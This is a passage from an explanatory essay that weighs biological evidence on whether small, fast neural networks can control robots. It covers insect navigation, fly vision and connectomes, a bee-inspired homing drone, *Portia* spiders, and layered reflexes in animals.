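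The result has other weak points. Natarajan and Staples designed the cooling system themselves, and they describe it as a skeletal model with no real physics. When they made the conditions harsher than in training, the modular network's lead over the recurrent one shrank from 26 to 6 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another test, the networks steered the exhaust of a simulated jet nozzle, and the modular network's average error was 0.39 degrees, compared with 1.01 for a standard network. But the standard network had no memory and was trained differently, so the modular design may not explain the gap.

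Both papers also test a narrower claim than the fourth premise. The modular networks have a central command module that sends signals to all the local controllers, and their parts learned together as one network. The models compared were all about the same size, and neither paper compares their response times. The results are modest evidence that dividing a network into specialised parts helps it learn, but they have little bearing on whether many small models can replace a large one.

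### A hundred and one forgetful agents

*Getting closer to the goal by being less capable* (Manrique, Klein et al., 2019) supports the use of simple parts by simulating a fruit-fly larva steered by 101 agents. At every step, each agent pushes left or right, and the larva turns by the difference. In one version, each push turns the larva about 0.9 degrees, so if 60 agents push left and 41 push right, it turns about 17 degrees left.

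The agents share a record of whether each recent turn brought the larva closer to the right direction. An agent that remembers the last two outcomes can face four histories, and a table gives it a push for each one. Every agent receives two such tables at random and uses whichever has worked better so far.

The larva got closest to its target when the agents remembered five outcomes. With less memory, there are so few possible tables that many agents use the same one. They all push the same way, overshoot, and then all push back, so the larva zigzags. With much more memory, there are so many possible tables that hardly any two agents behave alike. Their pushes become nearly random, and the larva drifts. With five outcomes, the agents form groups whose pushes partly cancel out.

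The model's paths looked like those of real larvae, and its turning rate depended on direction in a similar way. That similarity also appeared with many other settings, so it is weak evidence that real larvae use the best setting.

More memory hurt mainly because the tables were random. An agent that remembers ten outcomes could match a five-outcome agent by ignoring the older five, but a random table is very unlikely to do that. The agents also had no way to improve their tables. Trained networks can learn to ignore useless inputs, so the result doesn't imply that a robot's networks should be small. In Scientific American's *Artificial “Dumbness” May Be a Solution for Engineering Smart Machines*, the mathematician David Wolpert says that Manrique and colleagues didn't compare their model with any other, so it's unclear whether a single central controller would have steered better.

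## What insect brains show

A honeybee can forage several kilometres from its hive and fly home in an almost straight line. It does this with about a million neurons and a few milliwatts, much less power than the $5 chip in the butterfly-like robot needed. Insects show that one small, efficient brain can handle flying, navigating, learning and feeding. It is harder to work out how large an artificial network with the same abilities would be, and robots that copy insects have mostly copied one skill at a time.

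### Doing more with less

De Croon and colleagues argue from parsimony, which means getting robust behaviour from as few resources as possible. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favours the smallest brain that can produce the behaviour an animal needs. Small robots face a similar constraint because they have to carry their own computers and batteries, and their designers can no longer count on chips improving as quickly as they once did. De Croon and colleagues therefore think these designers should borrow insects' solutions.

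Many of those solutions reduce the computation the brain has to do. According to one theory, an ant finds its way by turning on the spot until the view looks most familiar. If it stayed still, it would have to work out what the scene would look like from every angle. Engineers have simplified control in a similar way. They first got an insect-sized robot to lift its own weight after they let its wings rotate passively instead of controlling their angle.

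Navigating by remembered views can take much less memory than using a three-dimensional map. One robot followed remembered views along outdoor routes of about 100 metres and stored 3 megabytes per kilometre. A typical three-dimensional map takes hundreds of megabytes, even for a single room.

De Croon and colleagues wrote that insects and robots could both benefit from more computing, for example to interpret complicated images. They also admitted in 2022 that nobody had shown insect-style navigation working reliably over long distances in large, real environments. Most studies had tested a single task, often in simplified surroundings.

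### Steering by apparent motion

Insects can compare distances without measuring any. To a passenger on a train, nearby trees seem to move faster than distant houses, and a flying insect sees the same effect. An object's apparent speed is

apparent speed = v × sin θ / d,

where v is the insect's speed, d is the distance to the object and θ is the angle between the object and the direction of flight. The result is in radians per second, and a radian is about 57 degrees.

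Suppose an insect flies down a corridor at 1 metre per second, 0.8 metres from the left wall and 1.2 metres from the right.

1. A mark on the left wall, directly beside the insect, appears to move at 72 degrees a second. A mark on the right wall appears to move at 48.
2. Neighbouring light sensors in a housefly's eye point about 2.9 degrees apart. The left mark takes about 40 milliseconds to pass from one sensor to the next, and the right mark takes about 60.
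3. The insect turns towards the side with the slower motion, which is the right.
4. In the middle of the corridor, both marks appear to move at 57 degrees a second, so the insect flies straight on.

The insect needs no map. It also doesn't need to know its own speed, because flying twice as fast doubles the motion on both sides.

Turning, though, makes everything appear to move, however far away it is. If the insect turns right at 30 degrees a second, the left wall seems to move at 102 degrees a second and the right wall at 18, as if the left wall were much closer than before. The insect would then turn even further right. Insects largely avoid this by flying in straight stretches with quick turns in between. Many also use their neck muscles to keep their heads steady while their bodies turn.

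The rule also works badly for objects straight ahead. There, sin θ is close to zero, so a post in the insect's path hardly seems to move sideways, however near it is. To avoid the post, the insect needs another cue, such as how quickly the post seems to grow. Locusts have a neuron that detects looming objects.

Technology Networks' *How Do Insects Navigate More Efficiently Than Robots?* describes a small wheeled robot that copies an insect steering rule: it steers towards the area with the least apparent motion. Thorben Schoepe built it at the University of Groningen with Elisabetta Chicca, and the neurobiologist Martin Egelhaaf helped to identify the principles that insects use. The robot ran a model of the neurons that might carry out this rule. The researchers wired the model by hand, without training it. Chicca argues that insects can fly without first learning how, so their brains must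 contain an efficient ready-made solution.

The robot kept to the middle of a real corridor, as insects tend to do. The tests with obstacles and small openings were in simulation, where the model again behaved much like an insect. These tests compared the model with insects, so they don't show that the robot steers better than one with a trained network or a map. The corridor walls had a random pattern printed on them, which made their apparent motion easy to see, so a white office corridor would be a harder test. De Croon and colleagues point out that studies of this kind often use richly textured spaces because apparent motion is hard to measure on plain surfaces.

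Apparent motion can also guide a landing. De Croon and colleagues describe a flying robot that landed this way using a controller with 35 simulated neurons, which ran 265,000 times a second on a special chip.

### How fast a fly sees

Mansour, Takalo and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*, measured how quickly signals change in a housefly's visual system. They held flies still, put fine electrodes into individual photoreceptors and the relay neurons that receive their signals, and showed the flies bursts of light like those the eye receives during a fast turn.

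When the light came in bursts, the fly's photoreceptors carried a usable signal at frequencies up to about 440 Hz, and the relay neurons up to about 1,000 Hz. The classic estimate of the fastest flicker a housefly can follow was about 230 Hz. With low-contrast random flicker, the relay neurons reached only about 255 Hz, so the fast signals depend on the kind of light the fly sees.

A detailed computer model suggests how this works:

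1. Six photoreceptors with slightly different views send their signals to one relay neuron, which averages out much of the noise.
2. During a strong burst, their combined signal exceeds the range that the connection can transmit, so the connection cuts off the peaks and troughs.
3. The clipped signal has steep edges, and steep edges contain higher frequencies than the smooth signal did.
4. The relay neuron therefore produces a sharp pulse each time the light brightens or dims.

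When the researchers connected only one photoreceptor to the simulated relay neuron, the effect disappeared.

A signal with frequencies up to 1,000 Hz doesn't show how many actions the fly takes per second or how quickly it reacts. After a flash, the relay neurons took 7.6 milliseconds on average to reach their peak. The fastest antenna movements began after 13 milliseconds, though about 25 was more typical. The fastest leg movements, in response to an approaching dark object, began after 16.8 milliseconds. Some leg movements took over 100 milliseconds to begin, and some flies didn't react at all.

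Mansour and colleagues also added up standard estimates of the delays along the shortest routes from eye to muscle, and got a minimum of 18 to 29 milliseconds. Since the fastest flies reacted sooner than this, they argue that signals don't simply pass from one neuron to the next with a fixed delay at each step. This part of the evidence is weaker, because they took the routes from a fruit fly's wiring and scaled them up to a housefly, and the fastest leg movement was only 1.2 milliseconds quicker than the lowest estimate for that route. The route has at least four synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to each other), so an error of 0.3 milliseconds per synapse would account for the difference. The difference for the antennae was larger, at least 8 milliseconds.

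*Tiny insect brain discovery offers a blueprint* (Scientific Frontline, 2026), which reproduces a University of Sheffield press text, suggests that robots could use movement to gather information instead of relying on huge computer networks. The idea is reasonable, but the experiments involved no robots and didn't test how large a network has to be. The fly's speed also depends on many units working in parallel. Each photoreceptor has about 54,000 tiny light-catching units, and a single relay neuron receives signals from more than 300,000 of them.

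### A neuron is not a parameter

Most parameters in an artificial network belong to the connections between neurons, so counting an insect's neurons badly underestimates the size of a similar network. In September 2026, Google Research, the Janelia research campus, the University of Cambridge and others published a complete map of the neurons and connections (a connectome) in a male fruit fly's central nervous system. *Мухе дали камеру и четыре мотора. Получился летающий нейроконтроллер* (Antipov, 2026) reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and about 125 million synapses. Many pairs of neurons are linked by more than one synapse, so there are only about 25.6 million separate connections.

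The table converts these counts into parameters in four ways and compares each result with the 7 billion parameters of Figure's large network. The value of 1,000 parameters per neuron in the last row is only an illustration.

| Method of counting | Parameters for a fruit fly | How many times larger Figure's network is |
|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | 166,700 | 42,000 |
| One per connection | 25.6 million | 270 |
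| One per synapse | 125 million | 56 |
| One per connection, plus 1,000 per neuron | 192 million | 36 |

Counting one parameter per connection is the closest match to how artificial networks work. By that count, a fruit fly's brain has more than twice as many parameters as Figure's balance network and about 12,000 times as many as the policy that flew ten quadrotors. If each honeybee neuron has as many connections as a fruit fly neuron, a honeybee's brain would have about 150 million parameters, not far below TurboVLA's 200 million.

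The true figure could be higher, because a biological neuron's response depends on its recent activity and on the chemicals around it, and a connectome doesn't record most of this.

The number of parameters needed could also be lower. A fruit fly's eye has about 800 facets, and the brain needs separate wiring to process the signals from each one. A participant in the online discussion argued that artificial networks can share wiring much better than brains can, so an artificial network could do the same job with fewer parameters. The fly's neurons also fall into 11,710 types, or about 14 neurons per type, which suggests a lot of repetition. Some of the wiring serves purposes that a robot doesn't have, such as courtship.

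Despite these large uncertainties, a fruit fly seems unlikely to match a 7-billion-parameter network, because each of its neurons would have to be worth about 42,000 parameters. So inferring "small model" from "few neurons" is fairly reasonable if small means tens or hundreds of millions of parameters. The inference doesn't support the idea that a few thousand parameters could do everything a fly does.

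A network with 25.6 million parameters would still be fast. If each parameter took 2 bytes, a Jetson AGX Orin could read all of them in about a quarter of a millisecond.

### What evolution and the body contribute

One objection is that evolution has already done most of the training, and engineers may not be able to find wiring as efficient as an insect's.

The reply is that this affects how much training is needed, which is separate from the size of the finished controller. Evolution was also more like a vast amount of trial and error with small networks than like distillation from a large one, because the animals it selected from had small brains themselves. Evolution doesn't do all the training, either. A bee doesn't inherit the location of its hive, so it has to learn what the surroundings look like.

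But engineers may not be able to find a small solution even if one exists. Some have tried to evolve robot controllers in simulation, and de Croon and colleagues describe how this process can get stuck on a mediocre solution that no small change improves. When the search fails, it is also hard to tell whether the network was too small, the training was poor or the robot's sensors didn't provide enough information. An engineer who then switches to a larger network may never find out whether a small one would have worked.

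The other common objection is that an insect's behaviour fits its niche and its body. A bee doesn't need to do tasks like loading a dishwasher, and it is so light that a crash landing usually does it no harm, so its brain can be less precise.

Defenders of the argument can reply that many robots have a niche too. A drone that checks crops in a greenhouse needs to fly, avoid obstacles, find its way back and recharge, which is close to what a bee does. Engineers can also copy the insect's body, and some have built drones that survive collisions. This reply works well for small robots with fixed jobs, the kind de Croon and colleagues have in mind, but it doesn't help much with a household robot that has to do whatever its owner asks.

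Copying the body is also difficult in practice. Some insects' eyes can follow flicker faster than 200 Hz and see in almost every direction at once, while a robot's camera commonly takes 30 pictures a second with a narrower view. Researchers have built artificial compound eyes, but nobody mass-produces them.

### Whether deadlines make brains bigger

Another participant in the online discussion suggested that animals need big brains partly because they have to act quickly. A wide, shallow brain responds sooner than a deep, narrow one, but it may need many more neurons to do the same job. If the suggestion is right, insects' brains may be larger than their tasks would require if speed didn't matter.

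If this is right, the argument from insects for small networks is even stronger. A computer chip can run many layers in the time a few neurons take to respond, so a robot could use a deeper network with fewer parameters. But this reading also undermines the idea that insects are fast because their brains are small, since it implies that they need extra neurons to be fast.

The housefly provides some support. The shortest routes from its eyes to its muscles seem to pass through only four or five synapses, and its vision gets faster by combining parallel signals. But these routes serve its most urgent reactions and may involve only a small part of the brain, so they don't explain the size of the rest. Brains could also be large for other reasons, such as the one the participant mentions, that each animal has to learn in real time, in the real world, without copying what other animals have learned.

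A better test would compare closely related species that have similar abilities but different deadlines. The participant gives one example of an animal with a lot of time, the jumping spider *Portia*.

### A spider that takes its time

*Portia* hunts other spiders, which often sit still in their webs. *Extended spider cognition* describes how it watches its prey from a distance, takes a roundabout path that often hides the prey from view, and arrives near the top of the web. It then lowers itself on a line until it can grab the prey. According to the participant, *Portia* can spend minutes or hours on a hunt and try another trick if one fails. The participant thinks this suggests that a tiny brain can behave very intelligently when it has enough time.

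*Portia* is a useful example because the slogan about small, fast, cheap models doesn't separate size from speed. A housefly's brain is small and has to be fast, while *Portia*'s is also small but can be slow when planning a route. If *Portia* plans well, having few neurons doesn't limit an animal to quick reactions, and the success of a small brain isn't always evidence for the value of speed.

The evidence that *Portia* plans is good. *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower from which it could see two walkways, only one of which led to prey. The tower stood in water, which these spiders avoid. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and sometimes walk past the wrong walkway first. All 15 species chose the correct walkway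 significantly more often than the wrong one.

The spiders are selective about taking detours. *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019) describes a later experiment in which *Portia africana* sometimes had a direct path as well as a detour. Spiders that had seen prey usually took the direct path when there was one, and took the detour more often when there wasn't. Spiders that had seen pieces of leaf instead of prey never took the detour.

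Cross and Jackson conclude that the spiders use a mental representation of something they can no longer see. That seems right, but the representation may be simple. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* notes that the spiders seemed intent on the start of the correct path as they climbed down. A spider that chose its path from the tower might need to remember only where that path begins, not the whole route.

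The evidence that *Portia* manages this because it is slow is much weaker. An hour-long hunt doesn't require an hour of thinking, since the spider also spends time walking, watching and waiting. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes one species that waits until its prey is busy wrapping an insect before it moves in. The same paper reports that jumping spiders and wolf spiders have the largest brain regions for learning and memory of all arachnids. *Portia*'s brain is tiny compared with a mammal's, but it may be well equipped for a spider's. A more direct test would be to shorten the spiders' time on the tower and see whether they chose worse.

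### A drone that flies home like a bee

*Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that finds its way home with a network of either 868 or 10,820 parameters. The larger network takes up 42 kilobytes. The drone partly fills the gap in long-distance navigation that de Croon, a co-author of the paper, and his colleagues described in 2022.

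Like many insects, the drone keeps track of home by path integration, which means adding up the distance and direction of every movement. After flying 30 metres east and 40 metres north, for instance, it knows that home is 50 metres away to the south-west. Small errors build up, however. The drone's sense of direction drifts by about 5 degrees in 100 seconds, and an error of that size puts it 13 metres off course after a straight flight of 150 metres. Bees have the same problem and correct it by recognising the area around the hive, which they learn on short flights before they start to forage. The drone copies this strategy:

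1. It makes a short learning flight around its home and takes pictures in every direction. For each picture, it uses path integration to record how far away home is and in which direction.
2. A computer rotates each picture in steps of 1 degree and varies the colours, which turns 36 pictures into nearly 26,000 training examples.
3. The network learns to estimate the distance and direction of home from a picture.
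4. The drone flies away, does its job and returns by path integration to where it expects home to be.
5. It takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives and moves a short way. It repeats this until it gets home.

In normal conditions, each of these last steps covers 13 percent of the estimated distance plus 0.1 metres. If the network estimates that home is 6 metres away, the drone moves 0.88 metres and looks again.

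The network has to learn only a small area around home, because 99 percent of returns by path integration in simulated search flights ended inside a circle around home covering less than 4 percent of the total flight area.

In an indoor arena, the real drone came within half a metre of home on all 48 homing flights. It succeeded on every full trip of 30 to 110 metres and on seven of ten trips of 200 to 600 metres. Wind caused many of the problems on the long trips by tilting the drone and its camera. The success rate fell from 80 percent on calmer days to 50 percent in strong wind.

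The smaller network has fewer parameters than the 2,084-parameter drone policy, even though each of its input images contains about a million numbers. So a network that processes images doesn't have to be larger than one that receives ready-made measurements, at least if it does only one task. But the smaller network wasn't accurate enough for the largest outdoor field, where Ou and colleagues used the larger one and placed objects on the ground as landmarks. They say it remains an open question how large a network a given environment requires.

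The strategy came from bees, but most of the rest was ordinary engineering. A standard autopilot kept the drone stable, and a laser, a gyroscope and a motion sensor provided the measurements for path integration. The image-processing network was conventional and used standard training, which usually ran on a laptop after the learning flight but also worked on the drone. A network modelled more closely on the part of an insect's brain that learns views performed worse.

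In simulated forests, Ou and colleagues compared their network with two other methods from research on insects. One compares the current view with a single picture taken at home. The other stores all 147 pictures from the learning flight and looks for the best matches. The network was more accurate than either, and did particularly well outside the area it had learned. They compared it with conventional map-making only on memory use, and it needed roughly a thousandth as much. A map would also let the drone plan a route to other places, while this network can only guide it home.

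This drone is good evidence that a small network can navigate, but it provides little evidence about speed. In that respect, it is more like *Portia* than a housefly. The network makes one decision per step, after the drone has moved and taken another picture, and the autopilot handles everything that has to happen quickly.

### A drone connected to a fly's wiring

Less than two weeks after the fruit fly's connectome came out, a hobbyist called SpikeCalls published a video of a small drone controlled by a simulation of all 166,700 neurons in it. The drone rises when a person shows a camera an open palm, hovers when they make a fist and descends when they lower their hand. Antipov reports that the simulation runs in real time and that its activity sets the thrust of the four propellers.

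SpikeCalls copied the wiring, but a connectome doesn't contain everything needed to reproduce a working brain. The simulation has to fill in how each neuron responds, and human-written software converts the camera image into signals for the neurons and their activity into thrust. SpikeCalls says there is no separate flight controller and no programmed response to the gestures, but nobody has checked this independently.

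Even if the description is accurate, this is weak evidence for the argument from insects. A very simple program could translate the three hand positions into the drone's three thrust commands, and the software that prepares the camera signal may already do most of the gesture recognition. People have also connected similar simulations to the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64* and to trading systems, none of which fly brains evolved to handle.

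SpikeCalls didn't report a comparison with any other controller. An informative comparison would be with a network that has the same number of neurons and connections but randomly shuffled wiring. If that network flew the drone equally well, the fly's particular wiring would have contributed very little.

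## Fast reflexes and slow brains: how nervous systems are layered

If someone bumps your elbow while you are holding a full cup, your arm starts to correct the movement before you can decide to move it. The springiness of the muscles resists the bump at once. A reflex through the spinal cord follows, then a reflex that also involves the brain, and finally a deliberate reaction. People who favour small, fast networks often cite this arrangement because it resembles a robot with a fast, simple controller underneath a slower, more capable one. The resemblance is real, but animals have fast lower levels partly because nerves are much slower than a robot's wires, and the upper levels of a mammal's nervous system are huge.

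### A tug on the arm

*Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* (Kurtzer, 2015) reviews experiments in which a motor suddenly moves a person's arm. The times below run from this movement to the electrical activity in the muscle, and the muscle's force builds up slightly later.

| Time after the tug | Response | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Muscles and tendons resist like springs | How tense the muscles already are |
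| 20–45 ms | Spinal reflex | The stretch of that one muscle |
| 50–100 ms | Long-latency reflex, through brain and spinal cord | The stretch of several muscles, and partly what the person intends |
| Over 100 ms | Voluntary reaction | Almost anything |

The spinal reflex is very simple. A muscle contracts when something stretches it, which is usually helpful, but not always. Suppose you are standing on a platform that suddenly slides backwards. Your body tips forwards and your calf muscles stretch, so tightening them helps pull you upright. If the platform instead tilts your toes up, your calf muscles stretch in much the same way, but tightening them tips you over backwards. The long-latency reflex distinguishes between the two situations.

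Kurtzer and colleagues had earlier measured this difference in the arm, using a robot that could push on the shoulder and the elbow separately. A push at the elbow also moves the shoulder, because the bones are connected, so they chose a shoulder push and an elbow push that both moved the shoulder by the same amount. The spinal reflex in the shoulder muscle was identical in both cases, but the long-latency reflex was stronger when the push was at the shoulder. They then pushed on both joints so that only the elbow moved. The shoulder muscle had no spinal reflex, since nothing had stretched it, but its long-latency reflex still opposed the push on the shoulder.

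The long-latency reflex comes about 30 milliseconds after the spinal reflex, which gives the nervous system enough time to take the mechanics of the whole arm into account. It also gets stronger when people try to resist a push and weaker when they try to give way, while the spinal reflex stays the same. Only voluntary reactions can pair any stimulus with any movement, such as flicking a finger when someone taps your foot.

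### Legs that recover before the nerves act

A fly has much less time to react. It has two small knobs called halteres, which evolved from hind wings and swing back and forth in flight. When the fly's body rotates, the rotation pushes the knobs sideways, and sensors at their base detect this. Beatus, Guckenheimer and Cohen (2015) glued magnets to fruit flies and used a magnetic pulse to roll them in mid-air. The flies began to correct the roll within 5 milliseconds, or about one wingbeat. Vision would be too slow, since even a housefly's relay neurons usually take longer than that to reach their peak response to a flash.

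Running cockroaches may not need a reflex to recover from a sideways push. Jindrich and Full (2002), in *Dynamic stabilization of rapid hexapedal locomotion*, mounted a tiny cannon on cockroaches' backs and fired a ball bearing sideways as they ran. The recoil pushed them sideways almost ten times faster than they ever move sideways in normal running. The sideways motion began to slow after 13 milliseconds on average, and the cockroaches had recovered after 27, without needing to take a new step.

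This doesn't prove that the legs did it alone, because a cockroach's fastest reflexes take about as long. Better evidence comes from *Rapid Recovery from an Impulse Perturbation to a Leg in Running Insects*, in which Dudek, Dastoor and Full report that a cockroach's hind leg with no nervous system attached starts to spring back within 5 milliseconds of a vertical push.

Neuroscience News' *Lessons From Cockroaches Could Inform Robotics* describes another test, in which Shai Revzen and colleagues had 15 cockroaches run onto a cart and then jerked the cart sideways. The cockroaches took about a tenth of a second to change the timing of their steps, although their nerves could have responded in about a third of that time. Revzen suggests that the nervous system may adjust the gait only once per step. If so, a fast-running cockroach is stable even though its gait controller has a low loop rate.

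Rough ground doesn't necessarily require more control. Georgia Tech's *How roaches run on rough terrain* (2015) describes cockroaches crossing obstacles up to three times their hip height with no detectable change in the activity of key leg muscles. That activity changed only when the obstacles were larger.

Engineers have copied this. *The neuromechanics of animal locomotion* (Ramdya and Ijspeert, 2023) describes RHex, a six-legged robot with springy legs that rotate in a rhythm set by a simple clock. If the legs have the right stiffness, the robot can cross rough ground without using feedback to adjust its steps. Boston Dynamics later sold a version that could get through mud, sand and dense vegetation.

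A robot with stiff legs would not get the same benefit, though, and not all insects rely on their bodies this much. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model of fly walking* (2025) notes that stick insects, which walk slowly, depend heavily on feedback from their legs.

### Rhythm from the spinal cord

Walking, swimming and flying all consist of repeated movements. According to Ramdya and Ijspeert, much of the rhythm comes from central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce regular bursts of activity without rhythmic input. In a simple version, one group of neurons swings a leg forwards, another swings it back, and each suppresses the other while active. When the active group's firing weakens, the other takes over, and the leg moves back and forth for as long as the circuit receives a steady signal to move.

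Vertebrates have these circuits in the spinal cord, and insects have them in the nerve cord, which runs through the body below the head. Neurons that descend from the brain start the rhythm and set its speed. Other neurons carry information up to the brain about what the body is doing. Sensors in the limbs adjust the rhythm, for example when a foot hits something.

Ramdya and Ijspeert describe several models that show how simple a controller for locomotion can be. In one four-legged robot, each leg had its own rhythm generator, which slowed while that leg carried weight. The generators were not directly connected, but the legs fell into a stable gait because each leg's movements changed the load on the others. Faster rhythms produced a trot and then a gallop.

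A walking body may not need a pattern generator. Geyer and Herr simulated a person with seven muscles in each leg, a handful of reflexes and a simple controller to keep the torso upright. The simulated person walked much like a real one and could handle slopes. In a model of a swimming lamprey, either pattern generators or feedback from the body could produce swimming, but the model withstood damage better with both.

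Researchers have learned what the lower level can do alone by separating animals' brains from their spinal cords. *Mechanical control* (Reynaga and Azizi, 2026) cites experiments in which animals without a working forebrain still moved their legs in a coordinated cycle. Cats with a severed spinal cord can learn to step on a treadmill with their hind legs and keep up as the belt speeds up. However, they need help with balance, and their brains can't make those legs start walking or turn. A headless fly can stand up and will clean itself if something touches its bristles.

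In other experiments, researchers disconnected a cat's forebrain but left the brainstem in place. Steady electrical stimulation of one small area made the cat walk, and stronger stimulation made it trot and then gallop. The researchers could control all four legs by varying a single number, the strength of the current. This is good evidence for the weak conclusion, that small models suffice for the fastest control layer. But the animals had lost most of what makes walking useful, such as the ability to choose a destination.

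### What the fly's wiring shows

Two papers published in 2026 each present a connectome that covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) presents the male connectome that the hobbyist's drone used, and mainly compares the sexes. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) uses a female connectome to examine how the fly controls its body.

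Researchers used the female connectome to estimate how strongly each neuron could influence every other one. If 20 of the 100 synapses onto neuron B come from neuron A, B receives a fifth of A's signal. If B supplies half of the synapses onto neuron C, a tenth of A's signal reaches C by this route. The researchers added up the signal over all such routes for about 24 billion pairs of neurons.

The neurons that drive a body part were usually influenced most by sensors in that same part. Sensors in the throat, for instance, had the most influence on the throat's muscles. Weaker long-distance connections join these local loops into groups for walking, feeding, escaping and other behaviors.

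The wiring suggests how one such group might handle a landing:

1. The fly sees a surface growing rapidly in front of it.
2. A neuron descending from the brain makes the legs stretch out.
3. A foot touches the surface, which activates sensors in the leg.
4. An ascending neuron carries this signal up and suppresses the descending one, so the legs stop stretching.

The areas that handle learning and navigation have little direct influence on the muscles. They seem to supervise, for example by suppressing a retreat when the fly smells something it has learned to associate with safety. The paper compares this arrangement to Brooks's subsumption architecture. The match is less surprising than it sounds, because ideas about layers in animal nervous systems had inspired Brooks. But those ideas could have been wrong, so the match is still some evidence for them.

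The influence scores mostly measure how close two neurons are in the wiring, and they ignore whether a connection excites or suppresses. A region that rarely intervenes but decides where the fly goes would get a low score. The team had identified the neurons on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses, and it warns that the scores can't replace experiments. Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that it is "kind of a mystery" how the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

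The female fly has 1,316 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but only 1,031 neurons that drive muscles, glands and other organs. Another 1,849 neurons carry signals up to the brain. The large number of descending neurons fits poorly with the usual picture of a brain that sends down a few simple commands. Ramdya and Ijspeert, for example, compare the brain to a puppeteer pulling a small number of strings. The connection between a fly's brain and its nerve cord can carry much more detail than the single number that may be enough to make a cat gallop.

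### A central switch

*Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates* (Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney, 1999) compares subsumption with the way a rat defends itself. The rat's spinal cord pulls a paw away from something painful. Its hindbrain makes it jump at a sudden noise, and higher regions let it avoid places where it has been hurt before. Each higher level adds a more flexible kind of defence, while the older levels keep working.

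However, they argued that vertebrates also have a central switch that chooses between competing actions, which subsumption lacks. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, seem to play this role. Such a switch would help with the difficulty Brooks's successors had in managing many layers. For 20 behaviours to be able to suppress each other directly, an animal would need 380 one-way connections. With a central switch, it would need 40, one in and one out for each behaviour.

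*Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) also links the basal ganglia to selecting tasks, as well as to learning and controlling movement. So the evidence from vertebrates doesn't support the idea that simple layers can resolve their conflicts without a central mechanism, though it doesn't show how large that mechanism has to be.

*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019) describes design principles that recur in mammals and in software that controls simulated bodies. One principle is to give each level different information. A lower level that receives only joint angles and forces can be simple, while a higher level deals with vision and goals. Another is to store frequently repeated movements in a form that runs quickly, much as distillation trains a fast model to imitate a slow teacher. Both principles favour small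 networks at the lower levels, but they assume a more capable system above them.

### Nerves are slow and wires are not

A signal takes 20 to 30 milliseconds to travel from a person's forearm to the brain, and about 20 to travel back. The long-latency reflex begins after about 50 milliseconds, so most of its delay is travel time. If the arm had electrical cables instead of nerves, the brain could respond about as soon as the spinal reflex does now.

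According to *Scale Effects between Body Size and Limb Design in Quadrupedal Mammals*, nerve signals travel at nearly the same speed in a 5-gram shrew as in a 3,680-kilogram elephant, so they take longer to travel through larger animals. An elephant would react very late to a disturbance at its foot if the signal had to go to its brain and back every time.

Unlike an animal, a robot with a large neural network loses more time to computation than to sending signals. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) estimates that signals take at least 1,000 times longer to travel through nerves than through an Ethernet cable, after adjusting for how quickly the runner's legs move. But a robot's large network can take tens of milliseconds just to read its weights. Moving that network closer to the robot's feet would therefore save almost no time compared with making it compute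 faster.

An animal's reflex circuit has to be near the muscle, while a robot's has to compute quickly. A smaller network directly reduces only computing time. If chips and software improve enough, the main reason to give a robot a separate fast layer could disappear, but an elephant would still need its spinal cord for fast reflexes.

Travel time can't fully explain why animals have layered nervous systems. A fruit fly is about 2.5 millimetres long, so even at 1 metre per second, a signal could cross its body in 2.5 milliseconds. That delay matters for correcting a roll in flight but hardly matters for digestion or feeding, and the fly has local loops for those too. Short connections also take up less space, and separate loops can all work at once. Robots could benefit from both advantages, so the comparison still has some value.

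The levels of a nervous system also overlap much more than the word "layers" suggests. Soteropoulos and Baker (2020), in *Long-latency Responses to a Mechanical Perturbation of the Index Finger*, found that the spinal cord contributes to the slower reflex as well as the fast one. Almani and colleagues describe nested loops, with copies of motor commands going to several parts of the brain. These copies could help the brain predict how the body will move, which partly makes up for slow nerves. The spinal cord therefore normally works with a great deal of help from the brain.

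The levels of an animal's nervous system also develop together. A young animal's brain learns to use the spinal cord while brain activity shapes the cord's connections. Engineers, by contrast, often build the lower level first. Ramdya and Ijspeert describe a four-legged robot whose learned policy adjusted a ready-made pattern generator, which made learning simpler but limited the robot to repetitive movements. They write that it is "largely mysterious" how the brain learns to work with the circuits below it.

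The most serious problem with using this analogy to argue that small networks can do the whole job is that the brain is much larger than the lower levels of the nervous system. A mouse has about a million neurons in its spinal cord and roughly 70 million in its brain. Even a fruit fly has about seven times as many neurons in its brain as in its nerve cord, and more than half of all its neurons are in the parts that process vision. A mammal's nervous system is evidence that a small lower level can handle reflexes and rhythm while a much larger upper level does the rest, which is also how engineers who favor large models would describe their robots.

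The fact that some nervous systems have a large top layer doesn't prove that one is necessary, since flies manage with a small one. But this argument relies on the example of flies, and the fact that nervous systems are layered doesn't strengthen it.

### Good parts, worse runners

If fast signals were all that running required, robots should already have been beating animals. Burden and colleagues compared the two part by part and found that engineers' components are often as good or better:

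| Part | Which is better | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stored energy per kilogram | Animals | Fat stores about 50 times as much usable energy as batteries |
| Stiffness of the frame for its density | Robots | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone |
| Power per kilogram | Robots | Electric motors can deliver at least 10 times as much as muscle |
| Touch and stretch sensors | Animals | A person has about 250,000, and most robots have very few |
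| Signal delay | Robots | At least 1,000 times shorter |
| Neurons and connections | Animals | Far more than in artificial spiking networks |

The last row depends on which artificial networks one counts, since Figure's large network has far more parameters than a fruit fly has connections between neurons.

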